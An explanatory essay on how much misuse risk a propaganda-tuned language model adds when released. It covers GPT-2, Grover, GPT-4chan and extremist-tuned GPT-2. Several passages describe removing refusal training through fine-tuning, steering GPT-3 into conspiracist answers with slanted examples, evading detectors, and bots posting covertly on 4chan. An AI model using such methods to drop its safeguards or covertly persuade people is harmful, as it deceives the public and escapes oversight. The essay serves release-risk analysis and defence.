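# Propaganda-tuned language models and the added misuse risk of releasing them

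## What tuning changes and what marginal risk means

A propaganda-tuned language model (the "tuned generator") is a text-generating AI model trained to write persuasive or propagandistic prose. Researchers build such models to study persuasion or to test tools for spotting machine-written text, and must then decide whether to publish them online, share them with a few vetted colleagues, or keep them private. People who run influence operations (organised and usually covert efforts to shift opinion among a target public) might obtain a published copy, but they can already download a general-purpose model of the same size (the "public model"). The decision therefore depends on how much danger the tuned generator would add beyond what the public model already poses.

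### Parameters, size and open weights

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust to improve the model's predictions on a huge body of text. A model's "size" usually means its number of parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has one version with 8 billion parameters and another with 405 billion. Many small models run on a laptop, while the largest need data-centre hardware.

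The cleanest way to measure the effect of tuning is to compare the tuned generator with the model it started from. Another model of the same size may perform quite differently. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that training data, architecture and training procedure also shape performance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen1.5-7B and Llama3-8B, among other models, on British adults. The two have similar parameter counts, but Llama's developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) and Qwen's on 4 trillion, so Llama's training took roughly four times the computation. Comparing a tuned version of Llama with Qwen would therefore measure much more than the effect of tuning.

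An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. With a closed model, users send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list five things that change when weights become public: more people have access, they can alter the model more deeply, they can run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw it nor monitor its use. Hosting sites can delist a model, but this does not stop anyone who already has a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, still rates delisting as a real barrier to casual misusers.

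A developer who wrongly withholds a tuned model can still publish it later, but cannot take it back once it is published. The case for withholding is weaker when the model was tuned from a public one, because anyone who downloads the public model can tune it too. NTIA notes that customising a model usually takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. Publishing the tuned model saves misusers the work of making their own, which may matter most to those with few resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern with safeguards, in which a professional team strips them from a model and re-releases it, and ordinary users then download the result.

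### Ways of specialising a model

The most laborious approach is to train a model from scratch on one kind of text, such as news articles. The model learns the style of that genre and little else. Because it wasn't tuned from a general-purpose model, there is no obvious baseline to compare it with.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a finished model further on example texts chosen by the developer. The model learns to imitate them while keeping most of what it knew. Preference optimisation also starts from a finished model, but it uses pairs of texts, with one in each pair marked as better. Training makes the model more likely to produce the better kind of text and less likely to produce the worse kind, so, unlike SFT, it also teaches the model what to avoid. Both methods change the model's weights, so anyone who copies the file also gets whatever the model has gained.

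Re-ranking leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The operator has the model write several replies to the same message. A second model, the reward model, scores each reply by how persuasive it should be, and the operator sends the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least twelve candidates at every conversation turn. Because the method needs only a model's outputs, they could also apply it to closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for which SFT was not feasible.

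The implications of much of the evidence on persuasive tuning depend on whether the gain came from training the model or from re-ranking its replies. If SFT or preference optimisation made the model more persuasive, the released weights would carry that gain. Re-ranking leaves the public model unchanged and uses a reward model to choose among its replies, so the reward model is the component whose release needs thought. A large effect from re-ranking is therefore poor evidence that a fine-tuned set of weights would be dangerous. Re-ranking also costs more to run, since the operator pays for a dozen replies in order to send one.

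### Marginal risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If one weights each possible harm by its probability and adds them up, the result is expected harm, written R below. The marginal risk of publishing a model is then

marginal risk = R(release) − R(no release).

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, use the same subtraction for an organisation that replaces an existing process with an AI system, and they point out that the answer can be positive, zero or negative. (A published propaganda model could come out negative if it helped people who build detectors more than it helped propagandists.) Their formula needs some care when applied to model releases, because publishing a tuned model doesn't replace the public one, which stays online. R(no release) is the expected harm in a world that contains the public model, whatever tuned versions other people make of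 it, and whatever else other developers publish. R(release) is the expected harm in that same world with the tuned model added. Subtracting the public model's estimated risk from the tuned model's would be a mistake, because an operation that switches from the public model to the tuned one adds only the difference in harm, but an operation that would never have started without the tuned model adds all of its harm.

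Marginal risk measures the harm that publication would add, not the harm that already exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that influence operations that use language models cause 100 units of expected harm a year, and publication would raise this to 104. The marginal risk is 4, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a unit represents. The figure doesn't show whether the original 100 was tolerable. In this literature, "marginal" has the economist's sense of "additional", so a marginal risk can be enormous, even though the word means "negligible" in everyday speech.

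Older safety-critical industries tend to set limits on total risk. The UK nuclear industry, in an example from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers increasingly assess how risk differs from a comparison case instead. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give a practical reason: catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so total risk can't be estimated reliably, but a comparison can be informative even when both levels are unknown. The result then depends on the choice of comparison case, so Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, expect anyone who claims that a system is "at least as safe as" another to justify the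 choice of the other system too.

### Comparisons that get mixed up

"Marginal risk" can refer to three different comparisons. The first is between the tuned generator and the public model, which are both downloadable but differ in their training. The second is between open and closed access to the same model, which differ in who controls it. The third is between AI and no AI, which means comparing the model with human writers and search engines.

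How risky a tuned generator looks depends on what it is compared with. It saves a great deal of labour compared with a room of paid writers, but so does the public model. If the developer releases it openly instead of keeping it behind a monitored service, they lose all oversight of its use, but this would be true even if the tuning had achieved nothing. Only the comparison with the public model isolates what tuning adds.

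Published definitions of marginal risk do not always separate the comparison of open with closed models from the comparison of AI with no AI. Kapoor and colleagues include both, defining marginal risk relative to closed models or to existing technology such as web search. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only when it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and from lesser AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency's example of a lesser model is one with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By that standard, a tuned generator with 8 billion parameters would be part of the baseline, however persuasive it was.

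Comparing a new model with existing ones can mislead if only the new one has been tuned for misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers assessed what they called differential harm before the company released its gpt-oss models. They trained their own model further for misuse and compared it with models people could already use, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which they tested as published. If OpenAI's model still fails to beat the others, that is good evidence that releasing it would add little risk. If it does beat them, the result is hard to interpret, because the others might have caught up after the same training. Tse and colleagues argue that assessors should judge open weights by the most a well-resourced actor could get from them through fine-tuning. Consistency seems to require judging already public models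 the same way.

Baselines also differ in date. A baseline can leave out modern AI altogether or include the riskiest models already available, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers make this choice inconsistently.

### How researchers measure the effect of tuning

Researchers cannot observe expected harm directly, so they report narrower quantities. The most useful is the persuasive effect, which is the average shift in stated opinion that a text or conversation causes, measured in percentage points (pp) on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with political statements and had some of them talk to a model instructed to persuade them. They then compared this group's average answer with that of a control group that had no such conversation. If the control group averages 50 and the persuaded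 group 56, the effect is 6 points. Many small shifts or a few large ones could produce this figure, so it does not mean that 6 per cent of people changed sides.

The same gain in persuasiveness can sound very different in points and in per cent. In the same experiments, instructing models to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. The gain is about two points, or 27 per cent.

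Other studies use the standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. A 6-point difference with a spread of 30 gives d = 0.2. Dividing by the spread lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but the same 6 points would give d = 0.4 in a group whose opinions were half as spread out.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given body of text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of about 20. If tuning on campaign leaflets lowers that to 12 on leaflets the model has never seen, the model has become better at predicting leaflets. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the model's own leaflets would persuade anyone, which only an experiment with people can determine.

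### Three views of the decision

One view, dating from disputes over model releases in 2019, is that releasing a tuned model adds little risk, because a misuser can already get nearly the same text from a public model of the same size. A second view is that tuning adds its own risk, because it can make a model more persuasive than its size would suggest, and people who could not have tuned the model themselves can use the finished version. A third view is that comparison with public models is the wrong test, because each release in a long series can look harmless beside the one before while the total danger keeps growing.

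## The view that a public model of the same size makes release safe

People who think release adds little risk argue that a general-purpose model of the same size is already public, so a propagandist gains little by switching to the tuned one. They also argue that an adversary who wants a better model can build one, and that publishing the tuned model helps people who try to detect machine-written propaganda.

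These premises concern different parts of the marginal risk. For each potential misuser, let g be the extra harm they would do with the tuned generator if they had nothing equal to it. Let c be its counterfactual availability, meaning the chance that they would have an equally useful tool without this release. Let d be the harm that defenders can prevent only because the model is public. Then, roughly,

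marginal risk = Σ (1 − c) × g − d,

where the sum runs over all potential misusers. On this view g is small, c is close to 1 for the misusers who matter most, and d is greater than zero, so the total is small and may even be negative.

The argument can still hold when g is large, if c is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tuned generator would let a state agency do 10 more units of harm, but that the agency has a 95 per cent chance of building an equal one anyway. Release then adds only 0.5 expected units of harm. If a hobbyist with no chance of building one got the same gain, release would add all 10. So if tuning makes a model much more useful, the argument holds only for skilled and wealthy misusers.

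### GPT-2 and release by size

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. It published the smallest and held back the rest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million-parameter model in August and the largest in November, and used the intervals to study misuse and detection.

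Critics answered within days. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), without committing himself to it. He estimated that reproducing the largest model would cost about $50,000 in computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. On this argument, withholding the model would stop small organisations but not a foreign power that wanted to sway an election. It would also keep the model from the wider community, whose defences Howard thought the most likely to work. The one benefit he saw in the delay was that it gave people a couple of months to prepare.

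The online magazine The Gradient published essays for and against releasing OpenAI's language model. Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. Eric Zelikman replied in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that people mostly inform one another in words, not pictures, and that readers who know about bots still can't tell which comments to ignore. But he conceded that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain from such a model could build their own, and he expected a copy to appear online within months.

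OpenAI came to accept much of this view. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published the smaller versions, because motivated people could reproduce the rest. They judged that staged release mainly affected misusers of low and middling skill. They also monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse, but from people who showed little understanding of the technology. This fits the view that release adds little risk, since withholding the model would have stopped only people who seemed incapable of using it effectively. However, they acknowledged that forum monitoring would not have picked up a state agency's work.

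Before releasing the largest GPT-2 model, OpenAI had better evidence than parameter counts. For a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, it generated 300 news stories with each of three models. Every story continued the opening sentence of a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. Only the first increase was statistically significant. OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that the small final gain made it "more inclined to release" the largest model.

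This is the strongest version of the equal-model premise, because it compares the new model with one already public and measures how readers respond. Comparing size alone would have led to the opposite conclusion, since the new model had twice as many parameters as the largest one OpenAI had published.

The evidence was still thin. All the stories were generated from one sentence about one foreign policy event. The gap between the models wasn't significant with 200 readers per model, but it may be real, and Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to confirm it. The largest model's best stories also seemed stronger, since 19 readers gave it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest model. Chance could easily produce that difference, but a real one would matter to an operator who generates many articles and uses only the best. An earlier round of the research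 eases this worry somewhat, because readers found hand-picked stories from both larger models about as credible as real *New York Times* articles.

Staged release has remained a common recommendation, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), though it works only if the later stages stay secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Five years after the GPT-2 decision, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, compared it to the problem of traders who are right about what will happen but get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024).

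AI21 Labs, a startup, relied on size alone. It had built a text generator called HAIM but, as OpenAI recorded in August 2019, released only a version with 345 million parameters, "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT‑2." (OpenAI first gave the size of its medium model as 345 million and later corrected this to 355 million.) Anyone can compare sizes quickly and without recruiting readers, but the comparison leaves out how easily a user can control the model. AI21 was working on controllable text generation, and GPT-2 was hard to control. A model that a user can steer is more useful for spreading a message than one of the same size that is hard to control.

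### Grover

Grover, the other model AI21 mentioned, was a news generator built to study machine-written fake news before it became common. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained it from scratch on news articles for *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), using GPT-2's architecture and three of its sizes: 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Few models trained from scratch have such a close public counterpart, so Grover offers a more direct test of the equal-size premise than most.

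GPT-2 continues whatever text a user types, so a propagandist who wants an article on a particular theme has to write the beginning. Grover treats an article as five fields: the website, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. The user fills in some of the fields, and the model generates a missing one based on those it has. Given a website, a date and an anti-vaccine headline, Grover can write the body, then make up an author, and then write a new headline that fits the body better.

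The largest version, Grover-Mega, took two weeks to train and cost about $25,000 in computing and another $10,000 in data. Zellers and colleagues saw the low price as a reason to publish, because real adversaries could easily afford it. By January 2026, a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $73 to train, according to figures that Willison (2026) quotes.

They also asked paid raters to judge 400 articles in four equal groups. Two groups were human-written, one from reputable news sites and one from known propaganda sites. Grover generated the other two from the same headlines, dates and other details. The raters scored Grover's news below the human-written news, but they scored its propaganda above the human-written propaganda, with an average trust rating of 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

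For the trust question, raters judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, so their answers mostly reflected style. A model trained on mainstream news may simply have made crank material sound more professional. The experiment did not test whether readers came to believe the claims. It also compared Grover with human propagandists rather than with GPT-2, so it shows what AI might add to propaganda but not what a specialised model adds beyond a public one.

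The team released Grover in stages. In June 2019 it published the code and the smaller models, and it offered Grover-Mega to researchers who applied. More than 30 teams had received it by the time Rowan Zellers explained the policy in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the model could do little damage for now, because detectors caught most of its articles and propagandists would still need a lot of human labour to direct it. He also argued that a serious adversary would train a larger model instead of downloading Grover, and that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build defences. The paper had found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, but this is compatible with the essay's low estimate of the danger, because an article can look professional and still need an editor to keep it to the intended message.

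On 17 September 2019 the team dropped the application form and opened Grover-Mega to everyone. By then, several months had passed and other developers had published large models. The team also thought that Grover-Mega had little to offer anyone outside research, because it was expensive to run and a free online demo already existed.

One of the large models public by then was CTRL, which Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* called the largest publicly released language model to date. It was also built for control, and *CTRL* (2019) describes codes that let a user select a subject area or a task. Another was OpenGPT-2, a reproduction of the full-size GPT-2 made in August by two master's students at Brown University. They had no experience of language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan,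 Cohen and colleagues, 2019) says that they adapted Grover's published code and reused most of its settings. Grover's first release thus helped create the public baseline that made its last release look harmless. Developers who argue that others could build a model anyway may have helped make that possible through what they have already published.

### Do generators make the best detectors?

Gokaslan and Cohen also justified their release by arguing that it would help defenders, an argument they based on Grover's results. Zellers and colleagues had trained several models to tell Grover-Mega's articles from human ones, using 5,000 examples of each. On a test set split evenly between the two, where guessing would get 50 per cent right, Grover-Mega itself classified 92 per cent correctly. The best of the other models, Google's BERT, classified 73 per cent correctly.

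"Defending Against Neural Fake News" attributes Grover's advantage over BERT in detecting Grover's articles to the way Grover picks words. To avoid producing nonsense, Grover draws each word only from the most probable candidates, for example those that together make up 96 per cent of the probability. Human writers have no such limit. If each word in a human article has a 96 per cent chance of falling inside that range, the chance that all of the first 500 words do so is 0.96 to the power of 500, or about one in a billion. An article with no improbable words is therefore suspicious, but only a detector that assigns roughly the same probabilities as the generator, as Grover does, can identify which words are improbable.

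However, much of the gap between 92 and 73 per cent comes from the difference in size. Grover-Mega has 1.5 billion parameters and the BERT model has 340 million. Grover-Large, which is close to BERT in size, scored 80.8 per cent on the same articles. So about 8 of the 19 points came from using Grover instead of BERT, and the other 11 from using a bigger Grover.

The 92 per cent accuracy also depended on having many examples of text from the adversary's own model. When the detector had few examples from Grover-Mega, its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. Adding articles from the smaller Grover-Large raised it to about 78 per cent. This supports publishing some model, but it also suggests that a weaker one can give defenders much of what they need.

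Solaiman and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a model that reads text but isn't designed to write it, to recognise the output of the largest GPT-2. It was right about 95 per cent of the time and consistently beat detectors built from GPT-2 models of the same size. A defender who works this way needs samples of a generator's output but not its weights. OpenAI had published such samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May 2019, when it was still withholding the two largest. Only the benefit that the weights add to the samples counts towards d, and these results suggest that it may be modest.

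Neither detector was accurate enough for a platform to use alone. OpenAI estimated that a deployed system would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. Suppose 1 article in 100 is machine-written and a detector is right 92 per cent of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 92 of the 100 machine-written ones and 792 of the 9,900 human ones, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. An adversary can reduce accuracy further by tuning the generator. When OpenAI's researchers tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector, accuracy fell to 76 per cent. Grover detected few of the texts generated by copies of GPT-2 that another team had tuned on extremist writing.

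One result from the Grover project strongly supports publication. A detector trained only on Grover's articles also recognised news written by the full-size GPT-2, with 96 per cent accuracy. Outsiders with access to Grover could therefore prepare for a model that OpenAI had not yet released. It is unclear how often this would work today, because the two models shared an architecture and a method of choosing words can leave the same traces in the text of both.

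### Equal size, unequal models

Grover's results are evidence against the assumption behind AI21's rule, that models of equal size are about equally useful. At both 124 million and 355 million parameters, Grover's perplexity on news articles outside its training data was more than 5 points lower than GPT-2's. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-2's training text included a lot besides news. Giving Grover an article's headline and other details lowered its perplexity by less than one point, so most of the advantage must have come from training.

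GPT-2's results on other text give a sense of how large a 5-point difference in perplexity is. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports results on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The smallest version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 29.41 and the next, about three times as large, 22.76. Perplexities on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but specialising in news seems to have helped Grover about as much as a large increase in size would have.

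Equal size can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his technical account, reports that the work took about 200 hours and that he spent only 600 to 800 euros of his own money because Google had lent him the main computing hardware for free. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

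OpenAI then helped Leahy test the model properly, and he reported the poor results in an *Addendum*. The table compares them with those of the largest and smallest versions of GPT-2. WikiText2 is the set of Wikipedia articles mentioned above, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and Penn Treebank is an older collection of text. Lower scores are better on all three.

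| Model | Parameters | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest | 1.5 billion | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million (later corrected to 124 million) | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
| Leahy's replication | 1.5 billion | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model did worse on every test than the smallest GPT-2, a public model less than a tenth of its size. The figures for the smallest GPT-2 come from Radford and colleagues, whose results for the largest GPT-2 differ from those Leahy quotes, but too slightly to affect this comparison. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and attributed the worse results to differences in the training setup. OpenGPT-2, which appeared two months later, had the same number of parameters as Leahy's model and roughly matched GPT-2 on most datasets.

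Leahy kept his model private anyway. He hoped to encourage researchers to take one another's safety concerns seriously. He also thought someone might use even a weak model of that size as a "shortcut" to a stronger one, because starting from its weights could save some of the computing. If he was right, testing a model only as published can understate the misuse risk it adds.

Parameter count can therefore understate or overstate the risk a release adds. By AI21's rule, Grover adds no risk beyond that of a GPT-2 of the same size, although it predicts news text much better. The rule also treats Leahy's model as being as risky as the one OpenAI was withholding, although it was weaker than one OpenAI had already published. The rule is even less useful for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so every tuned copy of a public model would pass, whatever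 its developer had trained it to do.

### What the view can still claim

Someone who stops arguing from model size can still argue that dangerous adversaries will get an equal model anyway. Leahy moved in this direction. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to openly reproduce GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. He later told VentureBeat, for its article *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3*, that the cost of convincing digital content was falling and that no single release decision would do much to change this trend.

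EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* makes a stronger claim. It attributes more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release to the paper that described it, because the paper showed others that such a model was possible. It also expects the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors to cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and considers it futile to try to keep the technology from them. In the terms used above, nearly all of the harm would come from people for whom c is close to 1. These percentages are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If less capable misusers together caused a fifth of the harm, a finished model that saved them the work could matter a good deal. EleutherAI would not, however, publish a model vastly larger than any in existence, because nobody could know what it might do.

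The other reply is that Grover's advantage in predicting news did not make it more dangerous. GPT-2's results suggest that a model's perplexity can improve with little change in its effect on readers. Between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions, perplexity on WikiText2 fell from 19.93 to 18.34, but readers' credibility ratings barely changed. Kreps and McCain explain that larger models improved more in accuracy than in believability, and that believability mattered more to readers, who often explained away the mistakes they noticed. If readers are that forgiving, a model that makes fewer mistakes may be only slightly more useful to its operator.

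Neither team showed articles by Grover and GPT-2 to the same readers, so the 2019 evidence doesn't show which model would have served a propagandist better. Solaiman and colleagues thought it unclear how to make such a comparison. They observed that Grover produced believable news more reliably, but that GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways.

This reply is right that lower perplexity doesn't show that a model is more harmful, but by the same reasoning, developers can't use equal perplexity to show that a tuned model is as safe as the public one. Preference optimisation, for instance, could make a model more persuasive without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, and might even make it slightly worse. A developer who wants to argue that a tuned generator adds little risk would have to measure its effect on readers and compare that with the effect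 of the public model.

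## The view that tuning for propaganda creates a new hazard

A tuned generator can be more dangerous than a public model of the same size even if it contains no information that the public model lacks. A public model may contain a great deal of information about an extremist movement and still describe it in the tone of an encyclopedia, refuse to argue for it, or drift off topic after a paragraph. People who take this view care about how much usable propaganda an operator gets for a given amount of skill and effort, which tuning can increase.

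### Five channels

Tuning could make a model more dangerous in five areas: persuasion, control, compliance, editing and access. A model can improve in one area without improving in the others, so each needs its own evidence.

The most obvious added hazard is that the tuned model's text may shift readers' opinions further than the untuned model's. Showing this would take an experiment like Hackenburg and colleagues', with readers randomly assigned text from one model or the other. Credibility ratings are weaker evidence, because a reader can find an article credible without changing their mind.

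Control means getting a chosen message in a chosen voice. For example, an operator might want a fictional retired nurse to argue against a vaccine through a long exchange with hostile strangers. Grover gave its users some of this control through separate fields for headline, author and website. A good test would give both models the same few hundred briefs and have judges who don't know which model wrote each text count the texts that keep to the message and the voice. Failures matter more than the average because a single post in which the nurse argues for the vaccine could expose the account.

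Compliance is how readily a model does what its operator asks. Developers train many public models to refuse some requests, and tuning can undo this training. Measuring the effect requires giving the public and tuned models the same requests and comparing the share that each attempts. If the public model already attempts all of them, tuning cannot increase compliance.

A tuned generator may also need less editing. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues judged that it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from a language model without significant human oversight. If a fraction p of a model's drafts are usable, an editor reads 1/p drafts on average to find one. Raising p from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the reading from ten drafts to two, even if the best draft is no better than before. Raising it from 80 to 90 per cent cuts the reading only from 1.25 drafts to about 1.1. The right measure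 is editors' time per usable item, with the tuned and untuned models held to the same standard.

Releasing a tuned model gives access to people who could not have done the tuning themselves. Solaiman and colleagues compared this danger to that of the DeepFakes app, which let unskilled people make fake videos, and LOIC, which let them flood websites with traffic. Both tasks had once taken expertise. The best evidence would come from giving novices either the public model or the tuned one and comparing what they produce. Download counts are a poor substitute because they don't show who downloaded the model or why.

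In the formula from the previous section, the first four channels raise g, the extra harm a misuser could do with the tuned generator. Access matters because c, the chance that a misuser would have an equally capable tool anyway, is lowest for people who can't tune a model themselves.

### GPT-2 tuned on four ideologies

An early test of the hazard came from one of OpenAI's partners in the GPT-2 release, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing. They wanted to know whether extremists could use such models to attract recruits or push ordinary online conversations towards extreme positions.

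They generated about 50 texts from each model, all starting with the same words about the greatest danger facing the world. They had no direct way to score ideology, so they listed the words most distinctive of each model's output and had a program sort the texts by topic. The untuned GPT-2 wrote about many subjects, while each tuned model used the vocabulary of its own ideology. The texts also fell into fairly clear clusters, though in one of the two sorting methods the right-wing topic was hard to recognise. The team concluded that the tuned models could produce "substantively consistent text".

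These methods can show that a text has the right vocabulary, but not that it makes sense or supports the right side. The sample from the jihadist model is full of movement terms but drifts into nonsense. The anarchist sample reads like a newspaper column on income inequality. Another text, from the white supremacist model, contained several lines attacking Christianity before returning to the usual targets. The team traced this to a manifesto whose author had presented arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them. The model had apparently learned the arguments but not their purpose. An operator would have had to catch that passage before posting it, so the experiment is better evidence that tuning controls style than that it reduces editing.

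It is even weaker evidence about persuasion. Solaiman and colleagues report the Middlebury team's view that tuning GPT-2 on narrower material tends to make its text seem more human. But the team wrote in its own account that it had not yet run its survey of readers.

Grover missed most of the tuned models' texts, but in the team's small test it labelled nearly all human writing correctly. The team argued that this could be enough to expose a network of accounts. Suppose a network posts 1,000 machine-written messages and Grover flags 2 per cent of them, or 20. If Grover wrongly flags 1 human message in 1,000, a network of real people posting the same number of messages would get about one flag, and the difference would be clear. If it wrongly flags 1 in 50, both networks would get about 20 flags and look the same. The argument therefore depends on a very low error rate for human text, which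 a small sample can't establish.

OpenAI listed the finding that people could tune GPT-2 for misuse in the same announcement in which it released the largest version.

A year later the center tested GPT-3, and the results complicated its earlier warning. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) call the tuned versions of GPT-2 brittle. Each had taken 10 to 12 hours to tune on a modest rented machine, could not easily switch ideology, and always wrote in the style of a manifesto. GPT-3 needed no tuning. It gave neutral and mostly accurate answers to plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but answered the same questions like a believer after the researchers put a few slanted examples in the prompt. It could also imitate forum threads with several participants and write in Russian, though with more grammatical mistakes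 than in English. To avoid cherry-picking, McGuffie and Newhouse published only results from their first or second attempt at each prompt.

GPT-3, a more capable general model, gave operators the control through prompting alone that had required tuning in GPT-2, and it was more flexible. That weakens the case that tuning creates a lasting hazard. But GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning adds little at a fixed size. GPT-3 also ran on OpenAI's servers, behind filters that McGuffie and Newhouse considered strong, and they worried more about an unregulated copy. They had still not tested the texts on readers, and recommended a survey to find out how believable and effective the texts were.

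Later work fills part of that gap. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* describes a survey in which leading experts judged fake incel forum posts and fake paragraphs imitating Islamic State magazines. The experts gave the fakes high credibility scores and had trouble telling them from real ones. This is good evidence that machines can imitate the specialised language of extremist groups, but it doesn't show that the imitations would persuade anyone.

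### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan to the public. He had made it by tuning GPT-J, a public model, on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a board on the website 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. He also let bots running on GPT-4chan post on that board without telling its users.

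The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. On one of those days, they wrote more than a tenth of all posts on the board, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Users noticed the flood of messages but disagreed about its source. Some suspected a government agent or a team of people, as Mellor (2022) recounts in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*. Empty posts eventually exposed the bots. Real users often posted pictures without text, and the model imitated them but could not post pictures, so its posts were blank. After Kilcher withdrew the bots, users kept accusing one another of being machines.

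Kilcher called the project a prank and said his critics had pointed to "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". He argued that any harm people could do with his model, they could also do with GPT-2 or GPT-J. He added that he had not released the code that posted the messages, and that most websites would block such a bot. He also told Vice that the model was useless for targeted campaigns, because it was hard to make it produce a particular message.

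In The Gradient (2022), Andrey Kurenkov accepted that someone could build a hateful bot from GPT-J, but pointed out that GPT-4chan reduced the work because it already produced hateful text by default. He thought the code Kilcher had published for running the model on a server would also help a programmer who knew little about AI, even if the posting software was the hardest part. Other critics objected to the experiment itself. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical imaging researcher in Adelaide, said that no ethics board would have approved it, since the 4chan users had not consented. Os Keyes of the University of Washington argued that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it to happen.

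The two sides were partly arguing about different channels. Kilcher's remark about targeting concerns control, and a critic's trials seem to support it. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, gave the model harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. An operator with a specific message would find such a model hard to use. Kurenkov's argument concerns editing and access. The bots posted too fast for anyone to check each message, so on /pol/ the model needed almost no editing. But readers there expect abuse and incoherence, which makes it a forgiving place to test the model. Compliance played little part. Cramer observed that Kilcher had needed GPT-J because GPT-3 had guardrails against this kind of use.

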